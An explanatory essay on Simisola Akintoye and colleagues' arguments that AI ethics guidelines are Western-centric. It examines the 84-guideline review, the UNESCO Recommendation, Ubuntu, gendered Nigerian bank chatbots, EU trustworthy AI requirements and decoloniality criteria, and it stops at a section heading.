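# Simisola Akintoye on Western-centric AI ethics and the case for African perspectives

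## Who wrote the AI ethics guidelines, up to 2022

Simisola Akintoye is a legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection and the regulation of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). She taught law at De Montfort University in Leicester, and Northumbria University in Newcastle now lists her as an associate professor in its law school. She was also the data protection officer of the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded neuroscience programme. She co-wrote most of her work on technology in Africa, including a 2022 article on Nigeria's digital identity programme, which appears in De Montfort University's *Recent Research outputs*. She has also co-edited two open-access books on AI in Africa. She edited *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023) with the philosopher Damian Eke and the information systems scholar Kutoma Wakunuma, and George Ogoh, who studies the ethics of emerging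 technology, joined them for *Trustworthy AI* (2025). The four editors also wrote the second book's introduction, *African Perspectives of Trustworthy AI*, and a chapter on decoloniality, the work of identifying and dismantling the patterns of power and knowledge that colonial rule left behind.

The editors argue that the principles now guiding AI come mostly from the Global North (the richer industrialised countries), and that African values and voices should help shape AI in Africa and elsewhere. They begin with a factual claim about who wrote the existing AI ethics guidelines.

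AI ethics guidelines are documents in which a government, company, professional society or other body sets out principles that AI should follow. Examples include Google's published principles and the Montréal Declaration, from the Université de Montréal. Such documents usually have no legal force, but it matters who writes them because they influence what engineers, funders and lawmakers regard as the ethical questions about AI.

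### The review of 84 guidelines

The editors take their evidence from a study by three researchers at ETH Zurich. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) asked whether the many new guidelines were converging on a common ethics. No database of such documents existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 usable documents through four web pages that collected links. They then searched Google for six English phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked up to 200 results for each, which added 28. They found 17 more by following up the references in these documents, and the last 12 by monitoring the literature until 23 April 2019.

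To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a closely related concept in its title or description, and take a moral position. It also had to be in English, French, German, Italian or Greek. The final collection had 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies issued 19 of them and government agencies issued 18.

Two of the researchers coded the texts and arrived at eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (doing good) appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

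Jobin and colleagues were cautious about calling the first five principles a consensus, though people often cite the study for one, because guidelines used the same word for quite different demands. In some guidelines, transparency meant publishing source code, while in others it meant disclosing how a system uses data, what its limits are or who has invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Justice could mean removing bias from a dataset or having a right to challenge a decision and obtain redress. The issuers also disagreed about whether developers, institutions or whole industries should be held responsible for harm, and whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

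Some of the principles also conflict. For instance, larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. The guidelines offered little help in deciding which principle should take priority. This matters for Africa because a country can adopt all five of the popular principles and still have most of the ethical decisions left to make.

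Issuers in the United States produced 20 of the documents and those in the United Kingdom produced 14, together about 40% of the total. The European Union's institutions and its other member states produced 19, and Japan produced four. Australia, Canada, Iceland, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates produced one each. Most of the rest came from international bodies, and African and South American countries were represented only through these bodies. Jobin and colleagues warned that richer countries were shaping the debate at the risk of neglecting local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

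### Was none of them made in or for Africa?

Eke and colleagues put the point more strongly, writing that none of the 84 guidelines was developed in or for African contexts. They are right that none was developed in Africa, as the issuers include no African government, company, university or association. The claim that none was developed for African contexts needs some qualification. No document on the list is specifically about Africa, but several address the whole world, and at least two drew on African thought.

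Those two are successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from a programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. In the IEEE Global Initiative's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, a chapter of the earlier version, a committee objected to the "monopoly on ethics" held by Western traditions and called for designers to consider others, including Buddhism, Confucianism and Ubuntu. The committee drew on the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues that whoever sets a technical standard also sets the terms for joining the global network of research. Approaches based on local values can therefore lose their legitimacy, in his view, when they clash with liberal democratic values.

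However, the committee also cautioned that "Western ethics" lumps together thousands of years of disparate ideas, and that a tradition's dominance does not make it worthless to everyone else. The later version, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, also names Ubuntu alongside Aristotelian, Kantian and Confucian ethics. This mention is minor and gives no African institution a say in the result, but it means that African ethics was not wholly absent from the 84.

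Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea that a person becomes fully a person through relationships with others. A common Zulu and Xhosa saying is "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, generosity and care for others are part of becoming a person, and someone who lives without them falls short as a human being.

Philosophers often treat Ubuntu as a form of communitarianism, the view that people are made who they are by their community, so duties and the common good matter at least as much as individual rights. African communitarians disagree about how far to take this view. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that the community confers personhood, while the Ghanaian Kwame Gyekye defended a moderate version that leaves room for individual rights. Communitarianism also has prominent Western defenders, such as Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel.

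The counts of principles hint that the guidelines gave these ideas little attention. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 documents and solidarity in six, where it mostly concerned job losses and the social safety net. These figures show only whether a theme was mentioned, not how much weight an issuer gave it. Ubuntu also does not represent the ethics of the whole continent. In the foreword to *Responsible AI in Africa*, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh points to an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 African languages and cautions that African ethics "is not one thing".

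### What the search could have missed

The review might also have overlooked African documents. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that their results could be biased towards English. They also included documents in French, which together with English covers the official languages of many African states, but excluded those in Arabic, Portuguese, Amharic and Swahili. They searched Google only with English phrases, so they would probably have found a French guideline from Senegal or Tunisia only if one of the four starting pages linked to it or a document already on their list cited it. Following citations also favours texts that people inside the network already read.

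At least one African document could plausibly have been included in the 84. Mauritius published a national AI strategy, in English, in November 2018, and the 84 include comparable strategy papers from India and France. A reviewer might reasonably have decided, though, that the Mauritian text took too little of a moral position to count. Including it would give Africa one document instead of none but barely change the overall distribution.

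A later review by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues covered 200 documents from 37 countries, published between 2014 and 2022, and found at least 17 recurring principles. In Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, Corrêa explained that earlier work had centred on North America and Europe, so the team sought out material from Asia, Latin America and Africa. Even so, Africa, South America and Oceania together supplied less than 5% of the documents. This is better evidence than the 2019 count because the team had deliberately searched beyond North America and Europe.

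*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, 2023) still has gaps. The team worked in five languages and acknowledged a language bias, and the review excluded academic papers. That exclusion may matter more for Africa than for Europe, because where few governments or companies have issued guidelines, more of the thinking on AI ethics is likely to be in journals and edited books.

The most recent count, *Governance Gaps* (2025) from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, differs slightly from the earlier ones because it covers AI policy initiatives of all kinds, most of them from governments. High-income countries, especially the United States and Europe, still dominate, but the institute also reports growing activity in Latin America, South Asia and, more recently, Africa. The imbalance in the original 84 documents therefore persists, though it may now be narrowing.

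### The UNESCO Recommendation

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the main counterexample to the idea that Africans were simply excluded from writing these guidelines. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who heads the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, chaired the expert group that prepared the first draft in 2020. She also wrote chapters for both books that Akintoye co-edited.

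African governments formally took part in negotiating and adopting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time, including nearly every African country. By contrast, a company's principles bind at most that company, and an EU expert group's guidelines represent Europe. The Recommendation is not a treaty and creates no enforceable duties, but member states are expected to report on what they do to implement it.

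The Recommendation shares much of its content with the earlier guidelines, including human rights and dignity, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It goes further than most of them on the environment and cultural diversity. It also lists living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies among its basic values, and explains interconnection by saying that every human belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when its parts can thrive. That is close to the idea behind Ubuntu. The resemblance alone does not prove where the wording came from, and governments later negotiated the text line by line, so one chair could not have determined it.

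The editors' claim is nearly right as a description of who was writing AI ethics in 2019, but it became less accurate after the UNESCO Recommendation. The list of 84 closed in April 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO's members voted on the Recommendation. By 2022, the guideline with the widest international backing had come from a group with an African chair. Anyone who says that Africa is missing from the debate has to explain why this does not count for more. One possible answer is that helping to draft guidelines changes little if African countries keep importing AI systems designed by others.

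### Earlier critics: colonialism and AI

Two papers from 2020 had already developed that answer. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, argued that large Western technology companies are repeating some features of colonial rule. In her account, corporations rather than governments drive the new colonialism, and they present it as a technical solution to a social problem instead of relying on force. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map population density across much of Africa. She argues that the company used it to appoint itself an authority on knowledge about the continent. She also holds that imported systems crowd out local products, leave countries dependent on foreign software and infrastructure, and often suit African problems badly.

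Coeckelbergh cites this warning with approval in his foreword, and adds that Africa is also a place of research, start-ups and innovation. The disagreement is partly about emphasis and partly about the empirical question of whether foreign investment tends to build up local firms or replace them. Birhane's examples show how replacement can happen, but they are too few to establish how common it is.

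Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac took a broader view in *Decolonial AI*. They examine where AI reproduces coloniality, the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule. They use "algorithmic oppression" to describe automated decisions, in policing for instance, that favour one social group at another's expense. Exploitation covers the low pay of people who label training data and the testing of products on populations with weak legal protection. Their example of such testing is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in Britain and the United States. Dispossession is the concentration of assets and rule-making in a few hands, including AI policymaking.

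They want developers to examine the assumptions built into their own technical work, and they want the powerful centres of AI research to learn from the places they usually set out to teach. They also call for new political communities that can contest how AI is used. These remedies demand more than fair representation, such as adding African signatories to a guideline, and their success is harder to assess because it cannot be measured by counting documents.

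The editors also draw on the idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term, distinguished two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credit, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of race. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to understand its experience, as with women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it. Eke and colleagues use the general idea, without Fricker's distinction, to describe a global debate on AI ethics that lacks African perspectives.

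## The 2023 case for African ethics in AI

In their introduction to *Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke and colleagues go beyond the complaint about who wrote the guidelines and argue for changing how people build and govern AI in Africa. By responsible AI they mean the ethical principles and duties of the people who design, build and deploy it. The resulting systems should obey the law, respect ethical principles and be acceptable in the culture where people use them. The editors do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

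1. AI is not neutral. Its designers build their own values into it, and most AI in Africa is a Western import.
2. Principles such as privacy, fairness and trust take their meaning from culture. The editors cite research on the Nordic countries, where cultural values influenced how national AI policies interpreted such terms.
3. The guidelines draw on moral traditions from outside Africa, although Africans will also use the technology.
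4. Africa has well-established ethical traditions of its own, so a global debate that leaves them out commits an epistemic injustice.
5. Imposing outside values risks alienating the users whom AI should help and producing systems that work badly for them.

This argument combines a claim about justice with a claim about usefulness, and either could be true without the other. A foreign company might study its Nigerian customers carefully and sell them an excellent product even if no African has any say in the global guidelines. African delegates might also win an equal say and then endorse the existing principles, leaving the products unchanged. The claim about usefulness is easier to test, by comparing how well imported and locally adapted systems work, but the editors report no such comparison.

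Another chapter offers mixed evidence. In *Towards Shaping the Future of Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma (2023) point out that facial recognition systems from large technology companies often misidentify people because of their race or gender. They describe a Ghanaian start-up, led by the Ivorian researcher Charlette N'Guessan, that trained its own system on more representative data for the local market. They give no error rates, but the example shows how a product can fail when its makers neglect African users. It is weaker support for building African ethics into AI, because a system that misidentifies black people is already unfair under existing guidelines.

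The three authors also list dozens of AI systems used across the continent in medicine, lending, farming and other fields, and conclude that Africa has taken to AI "in abundance". Alienation has evidently not prevented adoption, though local developers built many of these systems, and people sometimes use a poorly suited service because they have no alternative.

### From absence to injustice

The claim about justice depends on why African perspectives are missing. The editors take their definition of epistemic injustice from Byskov's *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?* (2020), which sets demanding conditions for it. Byskov argues that the discrimination must involve prejudice and leave people worse off. Those people must also have relevant knowledge, be affected by a decision they cannot influence, and already suffer from other social injustices.

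Africa's case meets most of these conditions fairly easily. AI affects Africans, African scholars have knowledge that bears on its design, and the continent is at a disadvantage in wealth and infrastructure. Prejudice, which Fricker (2007) also requires in *Testimonial Injustice*, is harder to establish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that, on this account, a listener who misjudges a speaker without prejudice does not commit testimonial injustice.

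Eke and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of why African perspectives are missing, though elsewhere in the introduction they mention some possible reasons, including shortages of AI skills and money and the small number of African governments with AI policies. In her chapter, Ruttkamp-Bloem cites a 2021 UNESCO survey in which 32 African countries asked for help building capacity and 26 asked for policy advice. These shortages may have unjust historical causes, but they do not show that the people who wrote the guidelines ignored Africans out of prejudice.

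In the foreword, Coeckelbergh writes that biases and stereotypes among Westerners probably explain why they forget Africa in discussions of AI. He recalls that the first thing he heard about Africa as a child was television coverage of famine, and says that many Westerners do not know of a single African philosopher or scientist. His explanation is plausible, but it is based on his impression of Western attitudes in general, and he has no specific evidence about the people who wrote the guidelines.

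Hermeneutical injustice is structural and doesn't require any particular listener to be biased, but it still fits the editors' account poorly. It concerns a group's own lack of concepts, and the editors insist that Africa has a rich stock of ethical ones. In their view, the gap is in what other people know.

Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that exclusion and biased systems reinforce each other. She uses AI researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between allocation harm, where a system denies a group some opportunity or resource, and representational harm, where it reinforces a group's subordinate position. If prejudice leads people to discount African researchers, fewer of these researchers will help build AI. The resulting systems are more likely to misrepresent Africans, which strengthens the prejudice. Ruttkamp-Bloem suspects a similar loop between hermeneutical injustice and allocation harm, particularly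 where people lack access to a good education. Her remedies include more diverse technical teams, easier travel for African researchers and greater recognition of existing African expertise.

This account specifies the role of prejudice and explains how exclusion could sustain itself, but it only partly fills the gap in the argument. Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks an analysis of social systems "may very well show" such a loop, but she does not do that analysis. Better evidence would come from records of how the committees behind the guidelines chose their members and treated African submissions. Someone who doubts the charge of prejudice can still accept the simpler complaint that people should have a say in rules that affect them. Denying them that say would be a political injustice more than an epistemic one, and it would justify many of the same reforms.

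African participation does not guarantee that African ideas remain in the final text, as Ruttkamp-Bloem found with the UNESCO Recommendation. Her expert group's first draft included a value called "living in harmony", which drew on Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. After governments, including African ones, negotiated the text, this became "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". She calls the result a solid compromise but regrets that the value lost much of its cultural content.

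### Persons, duties and the common good

Ruttkamp-Bloem expects African ethics to make a substantive difference to AI ethics, because much African political thought emphasises duties, whereas Western AI ethics usually starts from individual human rights. She draws mainly on Gyekye, who holds that human beings are social by nature. In his view, people inherit their values from a community and can realise their full potential only within it, rather than starting as self-sufficient individuals who then decide whether to join one. They have duties to care about other members' well-being, and these duties have the same moral standing as rights.

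Gyekye identifies the common good with goods that every human being needs, such as peace, dignity and respect, rather than with the sum of what individuals want for themselves. A policy could therefore satisfy most people's preferences and still damage the common good.

Other African philosophers give the community more weight. Menkiti, a stricter communitarian, puts the community before the individual, and Claude Ake argued that African moral thought recognises only communal duties and no individual rights. Motsamai Molefe accepts rights but ranks duties to others above them. "African communitarianism" therefore covers conflicting views on how to weigh the individual against the community, an issue on which AI designers might want guidance.

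Ruttkamp-Bloem uses the example of Masakhane, a grassroots organisation that develops language technology for African languages. Its principles include Ubuntu, kindness towards other members, and data sovereignty, which means that a country or community controls the data collected from it. If a company wanted to record speakers of a minority language, it might need only each speaker's consent under a policy based solely on individual rights. Under Masakhane's principle, the community would also have a say in who owns the recordings and how they are used. Ruttkamp-Bloem acknowledges that many of Masakhane's values, such as sustainability and openness, overlap with Western ones, and the differences are often in interpretation and emphasis.

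A common objection to communitarian ethics is that it lets the community override the individual. Gyekye himself says that people may not exercise their rights in ways that compromise social values such as harmony and stability, and an authoritarian government could easily use this principle against its critics. AI makes the worry more pressing. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma mention that Kenyan police use facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei, and that Uganda's government reportedly bought similar technology to spy on political opponents.

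In reply, defenders of the moderate view can draw on Gyekye, who says that rights belong primarily to individuals and that the claims of individuality and community deserve equal moral recognition. The community also benefits when its members exercise their rights, so a communitarian who dismissed rights would undermine communitarianism. And since dignity is part of the common good, a government that humiliates its critics harms the common good it claims to protect.

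This rules out treating individuals as mere instruments of the community, but it does not settle every conflict. If privacy and public order have equal standing, someone still has to choose between them in a particular case, and that may be the official who wants the surveillance. Ruttkamp-Bloem adds a firmer safeguard by insisting that any cultural interpretation of AI principles stay within international law. This sensibly makes individual rights a limit on communitarian ethics, but it concedes a good deal to the approach she wants to supplement.

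### Ubuntu as a correction to AI research

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, uses Ubuntu to criticise how researchers everywhere think about AI. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig classify AI systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so rationally or like humans. Dignum objects that all four combinations treat the system as an individual, in the spirit of "I think therefore I am". Ubuntu starts from relationships, so she adds a social category in which systems would reason about shared norms and act jointly with others. She also wants designers to model how a system changes the society around it, and how that change affects the system. She proposes these as directions for research and does not describe a working system.

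Dignum also suggests borrowing a rule from work on medical ethics, under which a breach of an ethical principle is justifiable if it is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships. The objection about overriding individuals applies to this rule too, since an employer could defend secretly monitoring staff by saying it makes the workplace more harmonious.

Dignum cites a better defence from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who grounds human dignity in the capacity to relate to others communally. On his account, human rights violations gravely disrespect that capacity, so a harmonious outcome would not automatically excuse them. Dignum does not explain how to apply the rule when it conflicts with his account.

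### Is Africa too diverse for one ethics?

The editors anticipate the objection that no single ethics could represent a whole continent. They accept that African societies are not monolithic but maintain, without offering comparative evidence, that Africans share values which different communities describe in different ways. Their answer also contains a tension, because the more general a value is, the more likely Africans are to share it and the less likely it is to be distinctively African. Most Africans would presumably endorse caring for others, for example, as would most Europeans.

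Coeckelbergh thinks ethics is partly universal, since all humans have similar needs, and that a global ethics can appeal to principles such as human rights. But he also wants AI ethics to engage with particular African communities and places. He thinks Westerners could learn from values often identified as African, including respect for family, truth and old age. He also sees possible links between African ethics and virtue ethics, which focuses on character.

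Western ethics is diverse too, so the diversity of African ethics is not a good reason to exclude it. That diversity is still a reason to be wary of designing one "African" AI system for Cairo, Lagos and Johannesburg. Some of the book's empirical chapters avoid generalizing about the continent by studying a single country. Tom Kwanya, for instance, asked data scientists in Kenya about the ethical concerns that might affect whether workers accept robots as colleagues.

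### Gendered chatbots in Nigerian banks

Akintoye's own empirical contribution to the book also concerns one country. With Wakunuma and the lead author, technology policy researcher Favour Borokini, she examined how Nigerian banks present their chatbots. For each of the 22 commercial banks listed by the Central Bank of Nigeria, they searched the bank's website, its social media pages and news reports. As of December 2021, ten of the banks had used a chatbot, though two had since withdrawn theirs.

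The authors classified each chatbot as male, female or neutral by its name, its avatar (the picture representing it) and other cues such as pronouns. Three names were female, one was male and six were neutral or missing, but seven avatars were female, one was male and two were neutral or missing.

The paper concludes that seven of the ten chatbots were female, but its figures are not entirely consistent. Its list of the seven includes United Bank for Africa's Leo, which it identifies elsewhere as the only male chatbot, and leaves out Stanbic IBTC's Sami. Its table also labels Ecobank's Rafiki as neutral, although the paper counts Rafiki's avatar as female. Six or seven of the chatbots are therefore female, depending on how one classifies Rafiki, which is a majority either way.

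The banks' descriptions fit a stereotype of women as polite and always available. Sterling Bank promised that its chatbot Kiki would never ignore a message, and First City Monument Bank's Temi told customers, "I'll always have time for you". Meanwhile, the press called Leo the smartest banking chatbot in Nigeria. The authors worry that such designs teach customers what to expect of real women. They link the pattern to a mostly male technology workforce, citing an estimate that women make up 18% of Nigeria's software developers.

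The study documents how banks presented their chatbots but does not establish what effect this had. The authors did not interview customers or designers, and the banks' published reasons for using chatbots do not mention how they chose a gender. The authors also cite a study of 1,375 chatbots that found a similar preference for female designs, so the pattern is not specific to Nigeria.

They first question whether banks need chatbots at all. Nigeria's unemployment rate had reached 33.3% in late 2020, and they suggest that hiring and training more staff might be a better way to improve customer service. They want product teams at banks that do use chatbots to consider whether a chatbot needs a gender and to follow guidelines for gender-equal design. Designers could also subvert stereotypes by making chatbots female in roles where women are underrepresented. The recommendations also call for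 gender-inclusive government policies and for banks to include women across their departments.

These recommendations complicate the call to build local values into AI. Companies often defend female chatbots as a response to customers' preferences, and Akintoye and her co-authors cite research suggesting that people accept AI more readily when it seems female. A culturally acceptable design may therefore reinforce an unfair expectation of women. The authors want designers to resist that expectation, even if customers are comfortable with it. Under the editors' definition, responsible AI must be both culturally acceptable and ethically responsible, but in this case the two requirements conflict.

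One could respond that the stereotypes are not authentically local. According to the paper, colonial rule suppressed women's groups and chieftaincy titles, and colonial schools prepared girls for domestic roles. Such history can show that a supposedly traditional attitude is fairly recent, but a value's origin does not determine whether it is good. Some precolonial customs may also have been unjust, and some imported ideas may be worth keeping. The call for local values therefore needs a way to choose among them. Human rights or Gyekye's emphasis on dignity could provide one, but either would sometimes require designers to go against what a community currently prefers.

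### The roadmap

The book's practical plan comes from Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma. Akintoye is not an author of this chapter. The three authors want work on responsible AI to proceed from the bottom up, with communities clarifying their own values and needs before governments agree on international frameworks. Their roadmap has three parts:

- **Decide what AI is for.** Africans should define its role in light of their own needs, hopes and fears, and consider who owns the data and algorithms.
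- **Identify the relevant values.** These could come from cultural practices and from communitarian ideas such as Ubuntu and ujamaa, a Swahili term that the authors explain as the spirit of brotherhood.
- **Involve the people affected.** Policymakers, companies, academics and citizens should design AI together, with participants from different countries, language groups and economic backgrounds.

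Akintoye and co-authors particularly emphasize ownership. They compare AI with COVID-19 vaccines, where the companies that held the intellectual property could limit who made and received them. They fear Africa will be similarly dependent if foreign companies control the data and algorithms behind its AI systems. But local control would be expensive, and they acknowledge that about 40% of Africans still lack electricity.

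The roadmap is more a list of things to consider than a plan of action. It does not specify who should organise or pay for the work, and it sets no deadlines. The paper also says that AI should amplify Africa's "positive cultural contexts", which implies that some parts of a culture should be left out, but it gives no procedure for deciding which ones.

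## The 2025 proposal for an African standard of trustworthy AI

The 2023 roadmap urged Africans to choose their own values for AI but gave developers no criteria for checking a system. Eke and colleagues took up this practical problem in *Trustworthy AI: African Perspectives*, published in March 2025. They ask what would make an AI system trustworthy in Africa and frame much of their answer as a reply to the European Union, which had already written its own answer into law.

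### The European model

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented its final guidelines in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

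1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data, maintain the data's quality and control access to it.
4. Transparency: people know they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of its decisions.
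5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits everyone, including future generations.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The group also piloted a checklist with developers and other volunteers. It released the final version, meant for self-assessment, in July 2020.

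The EU AI Act of 2024 gave many of these ideas legal force. It sorts AI systems by risk, with strict checks on uses in areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also bans a few practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse as a result. The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, so the editors overstate its reach when they list mass surveillance among the bans.

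The editors expect the Act to matter in Africa because of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. A company that sells in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, and other governments copy European laws. The editors cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which influenced laws including Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019.

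Eke and colleagues want AI in Africa to meet all seven requirements, but they worry that governments will adopt the European versions blindly, even though ideas such as human agency and privacy may mean something different in Africa. They describe the book as shaped around the seven requirements, but most of its chapters cover topics such as health care, funding, gender and road safety, so it doesn't give an African version of each requirement to compare with the European one.

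### Responsible people, trustworthy systems

The editors treat responsible AI and trustworthy AI as complementary. Responsible AI, the subject of the first book, concerns the duties of the people behind a system. Trustworthy AI concerns how to put those duties into practice, so that a system earns trust in the society where people use it. For a hospital's diagnostic tool, the developer's duty to treat patients fairly belongs to responsible AI, while testing whether the tool works on that hospital's patients belongs to trustworthy AI.

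The boundary is blurry, since accountability, one of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, is a duty of people. A more serious problem is that the editors often treat being trusted and deserving trust as the same thing. A standard for trustworthy AI has to establish whether a system deserves trust. People sometimes trust swindlers and distrust safe vaccines, so users' feelings about a system cannot settle that question.

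### Trust in African societies

In their introduction, the editors list words for trust from several African languages. The Yoruba *igbẹkẹle* means dependence, the Zulu *ithemba* also covers hope and expectation, and the Swahili *imani* means faith or belief. The Igbo *ntụkwasị obi* literally means placing one's heart in someone or something. The editors think these meanings show how central trust is to communal life. But the English word also overlaps in meaning with reliance, faith and hope, and the list includes no European languages for comparison, nor Arabic or Amharic.

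Their main claim is that trust is relational. Following the bioethicist Cornelius Ewuoso, they hold that trust makes relationships possible and is the reason relationships exist. In this view, people trust someone or something that is in harmony with the community and has proved reliable, respectful, open and accountable. For AI, this means asking whether a system preserves the community's harmony and benefits the group as a whole.

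The editors accept that most of these expectations resemble the EU's. The clearest difference is over privacy, where they expect "collective privacy" to take precedence over individual privacy. They do not define the term, but it presumably means a group's control over information about itself. For instance, a map of HIV rates could stigmatise a village without naming anyone. The GDPR would do little to help the village, because it protects identifiable individuals and does not cover anonymous data.

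Collective privacy could fill that gap if it were recognised alongside individual privacy rather than ranked above it. A patient who wants to hide a diagnosis from relatives needs protection from the community itself, and the editors' ranking would weaken that protection.

The editors also describe Europe inconsistently. In the introduction they write that the European perspective emphasises individuals over the collective. In the last chapter they write that the EU's requirements prioritise collective well-being, and they attribute the strong emphasis on individual rights to the United States. Placing Europe somewhere between the United States and Africa could reconcile these statements, but the editors do not do so. The European guidelines include both individual rights and collective well-being. The online guide *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial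 Intelligence* says they are based on fundamental rights, and societal well-being is one of their seven requirements. If Europe differs from Africa only in degree, it is harder to predict when an African standard would lead to a different verdict.

The editors think spiritual belief also affects trust. Where people trust ancestors and spiritual authorities, some may see AI as disrupting the natural order or challenging beliefs about the soul. The editors suggest dispelling misconceptions and aligning systems with spiritual values such as harmony and interconnectedness. Their claim about trust is plausible, but they cite no survey or case in which such beliefs changed how people responded to AI, and their remedy would make a system more acceptable without necessarily making it safer or fairer.

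### What the editors add to the seven

The editors add four items to the EU's list: usability in African conditions, accessibility and affordability, adaptability to local contexts, and decoloniality. They say the EU did not highlight these, which is not quite right about accessibility, because the European Commission says AI should be accessible to all, regardless of disability. Affordability is a more substantial addition, since a farmer without a disability may still be unable to afford a smartphone or mobile data.

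The case for adaptability is strong and fairly uncontroversial. In the foreword, Bernd Carsten Stahl of the University of Nottingham discusses a diagnostic system built on data from European patients. Researchers can test whether it works for African patients and, if it doesn't, can in principle fix it by collecting the missing data. Stahl contrasts this with questions of justice and the distribution of resources, which are not technical problems that better data could solve. The editors' answer to these questions is decoloniality.

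### Coloniality in data, work and ownership

Wakunuma is the lead author of the last chapter, with Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke. They argue that AI reproduces colonial patterns in several ways:

- **Data:** Companies in the Global North collect data from African users, often without adequate informed consent, and keep the profits. The datasets still represent African lives poorly.
- **Labour:** Technology companies outsource data labelling and content moderation to low-paid workers in poorer countries, including Kenya.
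- **Minerals:** AI hardware needs materials such as cobalt, which some people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, including children, mine in dangerous conditions.
- **Ownership:** A few large companies, mainly in the United States, Europe and China, control most AI research and infrastructure. Strict intellectual property rules make it harder for others to adapt their technology. Birhane had made a similar argument in 2020.
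- **Ethical standards:** The authors of AI ethics frameworks in the Global North often ignore African values, much as colonial rulers ignored the ethical traditions they found.

Journalists have reported extensively on Kenyan data workers, and the dangers of Congolese cobalt mining are well known. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, including those in phones and electric cars, so AI is only one source of demand for it.

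It is also unclear how much of this is colonial in origin. China never colonised Africa, and technology companies collect data from Europeans and Americans too. Some of what the four authors describe may be how dominant companies behave wherever they can. The authors could reply that colonial rule left African countries with less power to resist, which is plausible but would need to be shown for each country. An underpaid data worker has a complaint either way, but the origin might affect the remedy, because a claim for reparations would depend on colonial history, while labour law could raise wages without reference to it.

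Errors in the references make parts of the chapter harder to check. The chapter opens by claiming that AI often perpetuates colonial patterns of domination, but one of the two sources for this claim is listed as a paper on thyroid nodules in children. This looks like a mix-up with another work by an author called Arora. The entry for the EU AI Act is a 2021 regulation on assessing health technology. Neither mistake refutes the argument, and other works in the list concern colonialism and AI.

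### Cleaning the house

The chapter's central distinction is between decolonisation and decoloniality. Historically, decolonisation meant transferring political power from colonial administrators to independent states. Decoloniality deals with what remained afterwards in institutions, education and technology. Eke and colleagues compare decolonisation to getting a stranger to leave your house, and decoloniality to then cleaning up, repairing the damage, renovating to your own taste and making sure that the stranger only ever returns as a visitor.

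The analogy explains why the editors want more than to remove bias from an imported system. A company could make its facial recognition equally accurate for everyone and still own all the data and make all the decisions. The analogy also explains why the editors don't want to exclude foreigners, since visitors are still welcome to the house. It is less helpful on who "you" are, because a country contains governments, companies, ethnic groups and individuals who may want the house renovated differently.

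For assessing decoloniality, the authors propose five criteria:

1. Representation and inclusion: how representative are the datasets and the development team?
2. Community involvement: do local communities have a meaningful part in the work?
3. Cultural sensitivity: does the system reflect local contexts, languages and values?
4. Economic and social impact: does it help the local economy and empower people?
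5. Data sovereignty: who owns or controls the data collected in Africa?

They suggest finding the answers through impact assessments, audits, diversity metrics, certification and community feedback. They give developers six questions, which overlap with the criteria but also cover fair pay and the profits from mining.

### An invented example: a crop-advice app in Kenya

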